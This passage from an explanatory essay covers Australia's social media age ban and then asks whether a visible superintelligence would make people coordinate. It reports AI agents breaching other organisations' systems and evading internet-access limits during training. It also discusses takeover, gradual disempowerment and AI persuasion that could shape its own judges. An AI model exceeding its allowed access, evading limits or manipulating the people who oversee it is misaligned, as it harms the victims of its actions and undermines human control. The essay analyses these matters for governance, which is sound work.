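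eSafety also found no change in children's sleep quality, self-esteem, distress or general wellbeing. Before the law, 43.8% of children expected it to have bad effects on them and 19.3% expected good ones. Three months later, 19.9% reported bad effects, 11.5% good ones and 65.4% none. A few felt cut off from friends or missed group chats about homework, while others were glad to be under less pressure.

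These results cannot show whether keeping children off social media would improve their mental health, because most of the children were still on it. The regulator's survey also had no comparison group. The children were a few months older, which would normally mean more accounts, and a new school year had begun, which could explain some of the extra messaging. Louise Holly, a researcher at the University of Geneva, told Internazionale that nobody should have expected a turning point within three months. The regulator has scheduled further surveys at six, 12 and 24 months.

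### Why so many children kept their accounts

Most of the children who kept accounts had not needed to trick an age check. When eSafety asked how they had kept their accounts, half said a platform had never asked them to confirm their age, 37% had an account that listed them as 16 or older, and 18% said the check had got their age wrong. Some gave several answers. Only 12% had used tricks such as make-up or someone else's identity card, 11% had had help from a parent, and 7% had used a VPN, which makes a phone appear to be in another country.

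Luke Wolfenden, one of the Newcastle researchers, described the same problem to South Korean television. 정 and 신 report in *12세 소녀 죽음 부른 SNS 막으면 끝?* that platforms had asked only 66% of the teenagers in his study to confirm their age, usually by typing it in. He expects teenagers to look for ways round any rule, as they did with China's gaming limits, and thinks the government's job is to find and close the gaps.

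Australia's law should in principle be easy to enforce, because fewer than ten companies run the platforms it covers. But these companies earn money from their users and have little to gain from finding out that some are too young. A distiller in 1751 had to pay duty on the spirits he made, whereas a platform pays nothing until the regulator proves in court that it did not take reasonable steps to keep underage users out. By June 2026 no company had paid a fine, according to ABC News' *The UK is banning children's social media use* (2026).

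Wells blames the platforms rather than the law. The survey supports her on this, but a law that relies on companies to act against their own interests needs penalties that they expect to pay. The planned court cases will be the first real test of whether companies face such penalties.

### Age limits in other countries

Governments began copying Australia before its first results were available. John Perrino and colleagues at the Internet Society, which promotes an open internet, track these laws. By October 2026, Perrino had counted more than 60 countries formally exploring restrictions. *The World's Growing Patchwork of Age Bans and What It Reveals* (Perrino, 2026) reports that only seven had put a ban into practice. It lists eleven that had passed or introduced some national age restriction, including China, Egypt, Gabon, Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam.

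The table shows how far some of the best-known proposals have got, based mainly on accounts by Perrino and ABC News.

| Country | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | No accounts for under-16s on ten platforms | In force since December 2025 |
| Brazil | Under-16s must link accounts to a guardian, and platforms may not use endless scrolling or autoplay | In force since March 2026 |
| Indonesia | No accounts for under-16s on platforms that could expose them to harm | Announced in March 2026 and since adopted or introduced |
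| Malaysia | No accounts for under-16s on large platforms, with identity checks | Postponed from June 2026 to January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | No use by under-16s of a range of apps | Announced in June 2026 |
| European Union | A ban for under-13s and restrictions for under-15s | Proposed |
| Canada | A regulator could ban accounts for under-16s on platforms that cannot show they remove harmful content | Bill introduced in June 2026 |
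| France | A ban for under-15s | Blocked by the country's top court |

Perrino includes the United Kingdom among his eleven countries, although Khaama Press still described the UK's restrictions as plans in the autumn. Malaysia put off its ban after companies declined to comply and raised concerns about the security of identity documents. Estonia, Mexico and South Africa have ruled out or oppose a full ban.

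### Rules on design

Perrino finds that governments generally prefer to make platforms safer by design. Design rules might ban autoplay, switch off notifications at night or let users see posts only from accounts they follow. Perrino works with an organisation that takes a position on internet regulation, but the laws support his finding. Brazil's law bans endless scrolling, and New York's will restrict personalised feeds and night-time notifications for under-18s unless their parents agree, according to Internazionale.

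Australia has added design rules to its ban. On 25 November 2026 its parliament passed the Digital Duty of Care, which takes effect a year later and allows fines of up to 5% of a company's worldwide turnover (Daily Maverick, *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content*, 2026). The largest platforms could be fined tens of billions of dollars. Platforms must assess their risks at least once a year and warn the regulator before adding features that could be addictive (Goel, *Australia's new digital law could cost Big Tech billions*, 2026). Users will be able to choose a feed of accounts they follow and to sue a platform that breaches its duty.

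Industry groups object that the law is too vague and may lead platforms to delete too much. That objection applies mainly to the law's rules on content, such as material that encourages "hostile attitudes towards women". A ban on autoplay is easier to define, and an inspector can check compliance by opening the app.

Design rules have other advantages over an age limit. They can protect a sixteen-year-old as well as a fifteen-year-old, and a rule that applies to everyone needs no age check. They resemble the partial limits on gin and cigarettes, which mostly lasted longer than bans. A platform that makes its app less absorbing on its own loses users to its rivals, and a rule that covers every platform removes that problem.

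But design rules do less about the collective trap. A girl whose whole class is on Instagram still has to be there, even if videos no longer play automatically. No one has tested these rules across a whole country either. They would probably help most with use that people regret because of poor self-control, while an age limit, if platforms enforced it, would help more with children who stay on because their friends do.

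Lawsuits are also putting pressure on social media companies. According to Internazionale, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion and change its products to settle claims that it had deliberately built in addictive features.

### Privacy, evasion and young people's rights

Age limits affect adults' privacy too, because a platform cannot find the children without checking other users. The documents it collects can leak. In October 2025 the chat service Discord said that hackers had obtained identity photos of about 70,000 users from a contractor. Some of those users had sent the photos to prove their age. Governments reply that platforms can often judge age from information they already hold and can delete documents after use. This reply is strongest for adults with old accounts and weaker for people near the age limit. Each attempt to catch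 more fifteen-year-olds means asking more adults for proof.

Stricter checks could also push children towards less moderated parts of the internet, as Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd argue in an article that Khaama Press summarises. In Australia, more children used Pinterest after the ban began, but the survey found no large movement to obscure sites, perhaps because so few children had to leave the platforms they already used.

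Opponents of the ban most often object that children evade it. The Australian government responds by comparing the law to the minimum drinking age, as iTnews' *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (2026) reports. Malinauskas told CBS News that children use social media less when there is a community standard than they would without one. A law can be worthwhile even if many people break it, provided it reduces use. The minimum drinking age reduces drinking in many places, but Australia's ban had barely reduced social media use after three months.

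The argument about rights reached Australia's High Court in November 2026. Reddit and the Digital Freedom Project, a campaign group, argued that the law breaches the freedom of political communication implied in the constitution. Reddit's lawyer called the law a "profound restriction on political debate", according to AsiaOne's *Reddit blasts 'inept' Australian social media ban as challenge airs in court* (2026). He said a teenager shouting on a street corner could not reach as many people as on social media, according to HeadTopics' *High Court hears Reddit and Digital Freedom Project challenge*.

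Judges on Australia's High Court suggested that teenagers could use email or WhatsApp instead of social media, and one pointed out that young people had influenced politics for centuries before social media. The government argued that the social media age law protects developing brains from seven main risks, including addictive use, lost sleep, depression and disordered eating, according to Biometric Update's *Australia's High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law*.

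Email is a poor substitute for speaking to strangers in public. But the weak evidence on average harm is a bigger problem for the government, because restricting speech is harder to justify when a ban prevents less harm. International Business Times' *Australia's High Court Begins Two-Day Hearing on Under-16 Social Media Ban Challenge* reports that the challengers say parental consent, education and moderation would restrict speech less.

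The children restricted by Australia's ban had no vote on it, and neither did the teenagers covered by Britain's birth-date ban on tobacco. Noah Jones, who campaigned against the Australian ban, was 15 when it began. He has since turned 16 and is allowed an account again, whereas a British teenager covered by the tobacco ban will never be able to buy cigarettes legally. The shorter restriction is easier to defend, since parents and parliaments already decide many things for children of that age. Children's views still matter, though, and nobody has yet properly asked for them. The regulator surveyed parents, two thirds of whom supported the law, but left children's support for later surveys.

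### Accounts, habits and the norm

Australia's law has removed accounts and changed some people's beliefs about how many children use social media, but it has hardly changed how many do. The share of children who thought most of their age group used social media fell by 11 percentage points, while actual use of the restricted platforms fell by about 4 points. On average, children thought 13.6 was the right age to have an account, close to the minimum age of 13 that most platforms had set before the law, while their parents said about 15.

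The change in belief could still matter, because children who think fewer others use a platform may feel freer to leave it. One child told the regulator about feeling less left out because more friends were without social media. But eSafety notes that the belief may have come from publicity around the law rather than from friends losing their accounts. If so, the belief will fade as children notice that their friends are still posting.

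Parents' answers suggest that a new norm is most likely to form among families with children aged 10 to 12. These parents felt less pressure to follow other parents after the law began. Many of their children had never had an account, and delaying a first account is easier than giving one up. Some parents said the law had made it easier to refuse. However, about half the parents in this group whose children did use social media didn't know about it, up from 35% before the law, so the pressure may have fallen partly because parents see less of what children are using.

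The law's effect is therefore best judged by the children who were ten when it began. If most of them reach 14 without an account, the norm will have changed, even if many older teenagers kept theirs. The early signs are mixed, because 5% of the children surveyed had no account before the law but had one three months after it began.

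## Would a visible superintelligence make people act together?

Governments have had to set age limits for social media while researchers still disagree about how much harm it does. The effects are slow, and nobody can point to a single event or culprit. Superintelligence might seem easier to control, because a machine that outdid the best scientists, generals and salespeople would be hard to overlook.

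*People will try to make ASI* (artificial superintelligence) contains the closest published version of this argument, which a character called Bob defends against a character called Alice. Bob thinks an AI will need frightening abilities before it can take over, and that small catastrophes will come before large ones. He concludes that the danger will be obvious years ahead, and that people will coordinate because nobody wants to die.

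Nobody seems to have published a full comparison of superintelligence with phones and contraceptives, but it is easy to reconstruct. Phones and contraceptives change a society slowly, through millions of private choices, with no identifiable agent behind the change. A superintelligence would be a single, conspicuous thing. What everyone sees becomes common knowledge, which means that everyone knows it, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Common knowledge makes it easier for people to act together, because each person can count on the others to understand why she is acting.

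### What common knowledge adds

The economist Glen Weyl explains common knowledge with the story of the emperor's new clothes, according to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025). Everyone in the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked, but when a child laughs, they learn that others see it too.

In a 1968 experiment, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 10% of those who sat with two people whom the researchers had told to ignore it.

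The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky concludes that a fire alarm works mainly by making it acceptable to leave the building. According to Katja Grace (2021) of AI Impacts, he thinks no future development in AI will make fear of advanced AI acceptable in the same way, so people who are afraid will go on feeling embarrassed. Grace disputes this. A reader replying to her in *Beyond fire alarms freeing the groupstruck* finds very little evidence that people coordinate well ahead of a risk without something that creates common knowledge, and cites covid and Chernobyl. But these are examples of failure, and several countries banned CFC aerosol sprays before anyone had discovered the ozone hole.

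A visible failure also changes what campaigners have to ask for. Governments find it hard to justify acting against a danger that is still abstract. A warning shot is an event that reveals a danger before the worst has happened. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that after such an event, campaigners can ask governments to respond to something that has already gone wrong.

People can try to create common knowledge without waiting for a visible superintelligence. In late 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. The statement's declared aim, quoted in *The perpetual technological cage*, is to create common knowledge of how many experts and public figures oppose a rush. Signing lets others know what a person thinks, but it doesn't commit that person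 to do anything.

### Five actors who could pause

*An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) suggests that only a few people would have to agree to pause. Grace names four company heads who are building advanced AI while calling it a huge risk: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. She adds the leader of China and asks what would prevent these five from agreeing.

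Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pause works only if all five actors join it. If it works, each gains 3. If any actor carries on, those who paused each lose 1. In the first version of this example, an actor who carries on gains nothing. The second version is the same, except that an actor who carries on gains 4 if the other four pause.

| What the other four do | Result of pausing | Result of carrying on, first version | Result of carrying on, second version |
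|---|---|---|---|
| All pause | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| At least one carries on | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Let p be the chance that the other four all pause. An actor who pauses has an expected payoff of 3p − (1 − p), or 4p − 1. In the first version, pausing is the better choice if p is above one quarter.

If each of the four others pauses independently with a probability of 0.5, p is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06, and pausing isn't worthwhile. If a public event raises each probability to 0.8, p rises to about 0.41, and pausing is worthwhile. A probability of about 0.71 for each actor is enough, so the event doesn't have to make anyone certain that the others will pause.

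Common knowledge could help even without making anyone more willing to pause. Suppose each of the other four actors still has a 0.5 chance of pausing, but they have all seen the same event and will decide the same way. Then p, the chance that all four pause, is 0.5 instead of 0.06. However, each extra independent actor makes a joint pause less likely. If seven others each have a 0.8 chance of pausing, the chance that they all do is only 0.21, so a pause that needs eight actors is no longer worthwhile.

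In the second version, an actor who carries on expects 4p, while one who pauses still expects 4p − 1. Carrying on is better by 1, however likely the others are to pause. Visibility does not help, because an actor who is more certain that her rivals will stop also expects to gain more by overtaking them.

Penalties can restore the reason to pause. If the others can detect a racer and reduce her gain from 4 to 2, pausing is the better choice once p is above one half. That requires each of the others to be about 84% likely to pause, so the public event that raised the probability to 80% would fall slightly short. A stronger signal or a larger penalty would be enough.

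What people think they have seen also matters. Suppose an actor who races while the others pause has a chance r of causing a disaster and losing 20, and otherwise gains 4. Her expected payoff from racing is 4 − 24r. If r is above about 4%, this is less than the 3 she would get by pausing. An actor who sees a powerful weapon will therefore want to race, while one who sees a machine likely to kill its own builders will prefer to pause if the others do.

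People disagree widely about that risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from future AI advances at around 10%. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* cites a study in which sceptics put the risk at 0.10% and would raise their estimate only to 0.25% even if a series of warning shots killed 100,000 people. If that is right, some actors could still think that racing is in their interest after a disaster that everyone sees.

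### The incidents and responses of 2026

In 2026 the public learned of several incidents with AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. None of the agents was a superintelligence, so the incidents test only a weaker version of the argument.

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. In September OpenAI reported that another agent had got around limits on its internet access during training.

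These events don't fit the idea of a single conspicuous machine well. Hundreds of agents took part in the July attack, and outsiders understood what had happened only after companies investigated and published their findings. Anthropic announced its first breach more than two months after it happened. The public could see much less if a more capable system hid its actions or a company kept quiet.

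Still, the incidents led to more than talk.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some of its training | One company's pause |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has paused some riskier training for several weeks | One company's pause |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes *We Must Pace the Frontier* | Call for joint action |
| By 25 September | OpenAI says it will pause other training and testing in which its most capable models use tools | One company's pause |
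| 25 September | The United States announces an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents | Talks |
| 29 September | Six technology companies sign a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors | Voluntary joint promise |

In his essay, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that countries cooperate. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in whatever its rivals did. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and made the same promise, while Musk posted "Dario is right". Three of the four company heads on Grace's list had now publicly endorsed the same call, and each could see what the others had written, which is close to common knowledge. But they had endorsed a general aim, and the only firm promises, from Anthropic and OpenAI, were to let evaluators in.

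The companies' pauses are weaker evidence for the argument than they appear. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company, and a US senator was investigating. A company whose product has a dangerous fault has good reasons to stop and repair it even if its competitors keep working, so OpenAI could have paused without expecting anyone to join it. Its competitors did keep working. Anthropic launched a new model on 22 September and Google announced one on 30 September.

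Anthropic had already changed its rules in a way that resembles the second version of the example. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors.

*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities and pause together when one model fails. The company whose model failed would pause some of its work and notify the others, which would pause related work too. Researchers would then study the danger and put precautions in place, and the companies would resume only under agreed conditions. The failed test would give everyone a clear signal before a disaster.

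In September, the industry was still far from such a scheme. On the 1st, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level for cyber abilities in its safety rules. Anthropic released a new model the same day, and OpenAI began to release Astra two days later, with its most dangerous abilities restricted. Companies that agree to delay products together may also break competition law, so they would probably need a government's permission.

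The American government showed little interest in slowing AI down. In September President Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. On the day he signed the White House accord with the companies, he promised never to "stifle" AI. He called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it, and it sets no limit on how fast companies develop AI or how capable their systems become. Grace does not name the American president among the people who would have to agree to a pause, but it could hardly last without his support, because companies cannot punish a rival that breaks it.

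By early October these events had led to calls for action, pauses by individual companies and voluntary promises, but no binding joint limit. *Will there be warning shots?*, written in August 2025, calls the response to earlier warning signs "a collective shrug". It appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues for halting the race to superintelligence. The response in 2026 was clearly stronger, but it was only a few months old, and governments took more than two years to agree on the Montreal Protocol after scientists reported the ozone hole. The events suggest that visibility brings talk and precautions fairly quickly, but they cannot show whether a binding limit would follow later.

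### The atomic bomb after 1945

The atomic bomb was an unusually visible technology. After August 1945, every government knew what it could do and knew that the others knew. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several find that the bomb briefly made radical proposals respectable. Influential people seriously considered giving up the American monopoly between 1944 and 1951, according to one study Hatz cites.

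The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946 made the most ambitious proposal. An international body would control the raw materials for bombs and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself, so inspectors would not have to judge whether a country's reactor was really for electricity. In June the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a revised plan that added punishments no country could veto.

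The negotiators could not agree on who should move first. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to inspectors while only the United States had the bomb. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before it accepted such a system, which would have required the United States to disarm before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

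Hatz reports that researchers also blame Cold War tension, secrecy, domestic politics and fears for national sovereignty. The Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

The same visibility had spurred the Soviet project. Two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin set up a powerful committee to build a bomb quickly. *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* describes a similar danger with AI, because approaching superintelligence would threaten the power of everyone not developing it. Visibility may therefore lead governments to choose the second version of the five-actor example.

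*Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* argues that people tend not to act without a warning shot, and gives Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957, as an example of one that changed institutions. The United States responded to it by founding NASA and spending more on science and missiles. Americans acted together to catch up with a rival, which is different from agreeing with that rival to slow down.

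Binding limits on nuclear weapons came later. In 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to war. In June 1963 they agreed to set up a direct line between their capitals, and in August they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. The treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons followed in 1968. Hatz cites the view that the 1968 treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable and both gained from keeping the bomb from other countries.

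The AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in September resembles the 1963 direct line between Washington and Moscow. Such a channel limits nothing by itself, but it can help prevent a misunderstanding, and a treaty soon followed the earlier one. But the superpowers had first come close to disaster over Cuba, and they survived that crisis with their arsenals under human control. If a superintelligence escaped its builders' control, governments might have no later chance to negotiate.

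Nuclear accidents give another comparison. Fallout from Chernobyl crossed Europe in 1986, and governments agreed on two treaties within five months. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts to draft them. The treaties dealt with warning other countries and helping after an accident, but did not limit the number or type of reactors. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a voluntary plan. No international body for AI yet has the nuclear agency's combination of expertise and trust.

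### What a binding pause would need

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have drafted the kind of treaty that was missing in 2026. The United States and China would lead a group of countries in limiting the computation used to train AI. Training with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations would be illegal, and developers would need approval and supervision to use between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training some 2025 models took about four or five times the upper limit, so a developer could not legally train their equivalents from scratch.

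The treaty would enforce this by controlling advanced AI chips, which few companies can make and which frontier training needs by the thousand. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a supervised facility than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide (about $500,000 worth in 2025). Inspectors would check what the chips were doing. In the five-actor example, the inspectors would make a racer easier to catch, and sanctions would reduce what she could gain.

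The draft would also restrict research into better training methods, because these let developers do more with the same computation. This restriction would be much harder to enforce, since ideas don't require warehouses or power stations. Hatz notes that critics of the nuclear comparison object more generally that AI is difficult to detect because it is digital.

The treaty would be easier to accept than a ban on cigarettes or phones because people could keep using existing AI systems that the group of countries considered safe. Ordinary users would not have to give up a habit and would miss out only on future improvements. Most of the resistance would come from companies, investors and governments with a stake in the next system.

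Pauses with fewer members would achieve less. In 2025, Scher and colleagues roughly estimated that a Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone. If China joined but nobody enforced the limit elsewhere, they estimated that the next competitor might need a couple of years. They conceded that the political will for their agreement did not exist, and the American position in September 2026 suggests that it still did not.

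### Whether people would see the danger in time

Bob's argument depends on dangerous systems giving clear warnings while people can still stop them. The website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies rejects this, arguing that a system able to defeat humanity would have no reason to make a clumsy attempt first, so any visible disaster would probably come from a much weaker one. It adds that an AI's destructiveness would not grow in proportion to its progress towards superintelligence.

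A disaster caused by a weaker AI might also teach people the wrong lesson. Suppose a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon. Companies could blame criminals and say they needed to build more powerful AI to defend everyone. *The Lemoine Effect*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that a shock might never come or come too late.

Even the cause of a disaster could be unclear. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes a hypothetical AI that controls hospital machines and lets patients in intensive care die. News would come from one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power cut and another a faulty software update, while a patient's family might suspect murder. Everybody would know about the deaths, but it would take time to become common knowledge that an AI had caused them.

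An event can be obvious to everyone while its cause remains in dispute. Scientists have not settled whether the virus behind the covid pandemic came from an animal or a laboratory. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that even a small chance of a laboratory accident should have been enough to ban the most dangerous virus research, but most such research continued. The Hugging Face attack was easier to explain, because OpenAI had records of its agents and admitted what they had done.

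Preparation can make a warning more useful. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States invaded Iraq, although the Iraqi government had not carried them out. Some officials had wanted to overthrow that government for years and used the attacks as an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares use this case on their website to show that a shock can help people who already have a plan, even one that has little to do with the shock. A drafted treaty could be ready in the same way, though the invasion also shows how badly a response to a shock can go.

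### Losing influence without any single event

Gradual disempowerment would be harder to see than an escape or an attack. It is a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without any single takeover. A company replaces some of its staff with AI because its competitors have done so. As wages shrink, a government relies more on taxes from AI companies and less on taxes from workers, so it has less reason to listen to workers. AI systems write more of the news, films and conversation from which people form their opinions, and each of these changes makes the others harder to resist.

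A superintelligence could take over decisions too gradually for people to notice. If the share of a ministry's decisions that officials made themselves fell by 2% every month, it would halve in less than three years, though no month would look very different from the one before. People have had the same difficulty with phones and falling birth rates, so the visibility argument would not apply to a superintelligence that arrived this way.

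One reply is that people would still own the AI systems. They could live on investments or on taxes paid by AI companies, and owners with good AI advisers would notice if their influence was shrinking. But many people own very little, and somebody who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect her property, because she can't earn more if she loses it, as a worker can.

Another reply is that powerful people usually notice when they are losing power. The decline of Europe's kings was clearly visible, though it is sometimes given as an example of a slow loss because the British king still signs laws he has no real say in. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded, and James II was driven out. If AI weakened today's presidents and company heads, they would probably resist too.

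However, a president could keep her own power while most citizens lost theirs. She would then have little reason to raise the alarm. People who noticed could also face the same problem as the five actors, because a company or country that kept people in charge might fall behind those that did not. The replies make it less likely that a loss of influence would go completely unnoticed, but they don't show that people would act together to prevent it.

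Regular measurement could make some of the change visible. Governments could publish how many of their decisions AI systems make without review, or what share of national income goes to wages. People would need to agree on a threshold in advance, since otherwise each year's figure would seem normal compared with the last. Even then, the figures would show only that people were doing less, and some might welcome that.

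### A system that shapes its own judges

A superintelligence could also influence the people deciding whether to limit it. Current systems already persuade well. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI outperformed champion debaters at changing people's minds and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. Persuading someone to give to charity is much easier than persuading a parliament to drop a safety law, but a superintelligence would presumably be better than current systems at both.

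A persuasive AI could win voters' approval, much as the imaginary drug would win its users' approval by removing their wish to stop. The AI could do this without lying, by choosing which true facts each voter heard. Their approval would then be poor evidence that they had chosen freely.

Private persuasion could also weaken common knowledge, which Weyl argues that social media and current ideas of superintelligence both undermine. Millions of people talking to an AI each have their own conversation, unlike a crowd watching the emperor's procession together. One voter may hear that the system is harmless and another that a ban would put her out of work. Neither knows what the other has heard, so they have less shared knowledge to act on.

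Rival AI systems might correct one another. People who wanted a limit could use AI to argue for it. They might not need as many machines as their opponents, because nobody can read more than a few hours of argument a day. But this works only if people want to hear the other side. If the most persuasive systems have already shaped people's tastes, they may prefer those systems' arguments.

Setting a limit before such a system exists would be safer. The draft treaty tries to do this by stopping training early, while its supporters still have to persuade only other people. This is still hard, because a parliament would have to act on a forecast, without the visible superintelligence that was supposed to make agreement easier.

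## AI as a means of collective control

An AI system can help a parliament or a group of parents agree on a limit without being superintelligent. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) proposes that people build such tools instead of waiting for the market to supply them. Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, points out that a small team can build a useful tool by itself, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires many people to agree.

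The tools would help with different steps of collective control, but they would not make people want to limit a technology. Forecasting might reveal a harm before a technology spreads. Negotiation tools could help people act together, and tools for checking and arbitration could help them enforce and maintain a limit.

### Negotiation among many parties

Thirty families form 435 pairs, so they can't all talk everything over with one another. An AI system could interview all 30 at once. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* (spring 2026) describes a system in which each party tells an AI delegate what it wants and what it could accept. The delegates bargain through a neutral mediator, which receives private information from every side but doesn't pass it on. Each party then sees a proposal and an explanation of why a better one would be hard to get.

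Parts of this already exist. In 2024 Google DeepMind published tests of the Habermas Machine on several thousand people in Britain. Participants wrote down their opinions on a political question, and a language model drafted several statements for the group. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, and the system chose the one with the broadest predicted support. Participants criticised that draft, and the system revised it. Participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups tended to be less divided afterwards.

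However, participants in these tests could agree with a statement without having to give anything up. Taiwan went further in 2015, when it used Polis to help decide how to regulate Uber. Polis is a simpler program that groups people by how they vote on one another's statements and identifies the statements that opposing groups both support. Several of these statements later became part of the rules.

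AI delegates that bargain for people over high stakes are still only a rough idea. Forethought says that the security they would need isn't possible today, and that nobody knows how to make an AI system reliably serve a person's deeper interests rather than please her in the short term. Economists have also proved that no bargaining procedure can both make honesty always the best strategy and find every worthwhile deal, so Forethought hopes only to make lying rarely useful.

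### A class that wants to stay off Instagram

Suppose the families of 30 pupils are thinking of keeping their children off Instagram until they are 16. The numbers are invented.

| Number of families | When they would keep their child off |
|---|---|
| 2 | Whatever the others do |
| 8 | If at least 10 families do so in all |
| 10 | If at least 20 families do so in all |
| 6 | If at least 28 families do so in all |
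| 4 | Never |

If parents only watch what others do, two families keep their children off the technology and no other families follow. A mediator that asks each family privately can find a better result. Twenty families would accept a limit if it covered all 20 of them. A limit could not cover 28 families because only 26 would ever agree to one.

A spreadsheet could do this sum. AI would be more useful for finding out why six families want 28 and whether other terms would satisfy them. For example, the football team might arrange its matches on Instagram. If the coach switches to email and those six families then need only 25, the limit can cover 26 children.

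Exaggerating how many families must take part is risky. If one of the ten families that need a limit to cover 20 families says it needs 25, only 19 will accept a limit covering 20. The deal then shrinks to ten families, and the bluffer's child stays on Instagram. Lying to get an exception is more tempting. If the mediator lets a child keep an account because her cousins abroad use it, other parents will falsely claim the same reason.

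A mediator that finds the right terms still leaves parents with the enforcement problem that a smartphone pledge has.

### Checking compliance without revealing secrets

Social media platforms know far more than Australia's regulator does about who their users are. In a scheme sketched by Forethought, two organisations agree on a set of questions and hire an AI auditor to answer them. The auditor reads all the records of the organisation under inspection and asks for anything that seems to be missing. Along with its answers, it reports how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it, and then deletes its copy of the records. An auditor at Instagram could estimate how many accounts belong to children under 16 and report what the company did about them. The regulator would get this information without seeing any child's messages or the company's code.

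A much narrower kind of confidential check is already in use, and it relies on cryptography rather than AI. A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In 2025 Google added such proofs to its phone wallet, so that users can prove they are over a certain age without disclosing their name or date of birth. This would remove much of the loss of privacy that an age limit causes, but it does not verify who is holding the phone. A child could use a parent's phone, much as South Korean children used a parent's identity number to get round the gaming curfew.

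Forethought orders its six main sketches roughly from most to least achievable, and puts confidential checking last. A dishonest company could show the auditor doctored records. Forethought suggests that developers start by building systems that try to tell real records from fake ones. The scientists who traced CFC-11 to eastern China avoided the problem of doctored records by measuring the air in neighbouring countries. A regulator could likewise survey children, as Australia's does, and compare their answers with the auditor's findings.

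### Arbitration

People may avoid a useful agreement because a dispute about it would be slow and expensive to settle. An AI arbitrator would review the agreement, the relevant records and each side's evidence, consider the case from several points of view, and give a decision with reasons. Money deposited by both sides could go to the winner automatically. Under Forethought's plan, the loser could pay a small fee for a second review, or more for a human review, and could ultimately go to court.

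AI arbitration is further along in practice than confidential auditing. In late 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for construction disputes argued only in writing, with a human arbitrator reviewing the result. These disputes suit AI arbitration because the contract is written down and both sides are businesses. Forethought says that current systems lack a way to handle conflicting digital evidence about events in the physical world. A dispute over whether a child used Instagram on her brother's phone would involve such evidence. People also need good reasons to believe that an arbitrator is impartial before they let it decide anything important, and courts have to accept its decisions.

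### Forecasting social effects

Good forecasts would weaken Collingridge's dilemma, because people would know more about a technology's effects while they could still change the technology. Forethought sketches "scenario planning on tap", in which a user describes a course of action, gets back detailed accounts of what might follow, and can question them. For a new app, a government could supply the design, the results of a small trial and the history of similar products. It might get back the probability that, within three years, teenagers will sleep at least 15 minutes less a night.

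Researchers already score AI systems on forecasts that can be checked within weeks or months. But a forecast about marriage or friendship might take twenty years to check, and only a few dozen technologies have changed societies enough to serve as practice cases. One test would be to train a system only on texts written before 1995 and then ask it to predict how mobile phones would change society.

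Somebody also has to ask the right question. In 1960 a forecaster could have correctly predicted how many pregnancies the pill would prevent but missed its possible effect on medical schools, because nobody thought to ask about it.

Even imperfect forecasts could help. Forethought suggests that an AI system with a strong forecasting record could give opposing sides shared expectations. But a company could pay for a forecast that suited it, much as the makers of leaded petrol paid for research. To guard against this, the system's record would have to be public, and both sides would have to choose the system before they knew its forecast.

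### Whether humanity will choose its future

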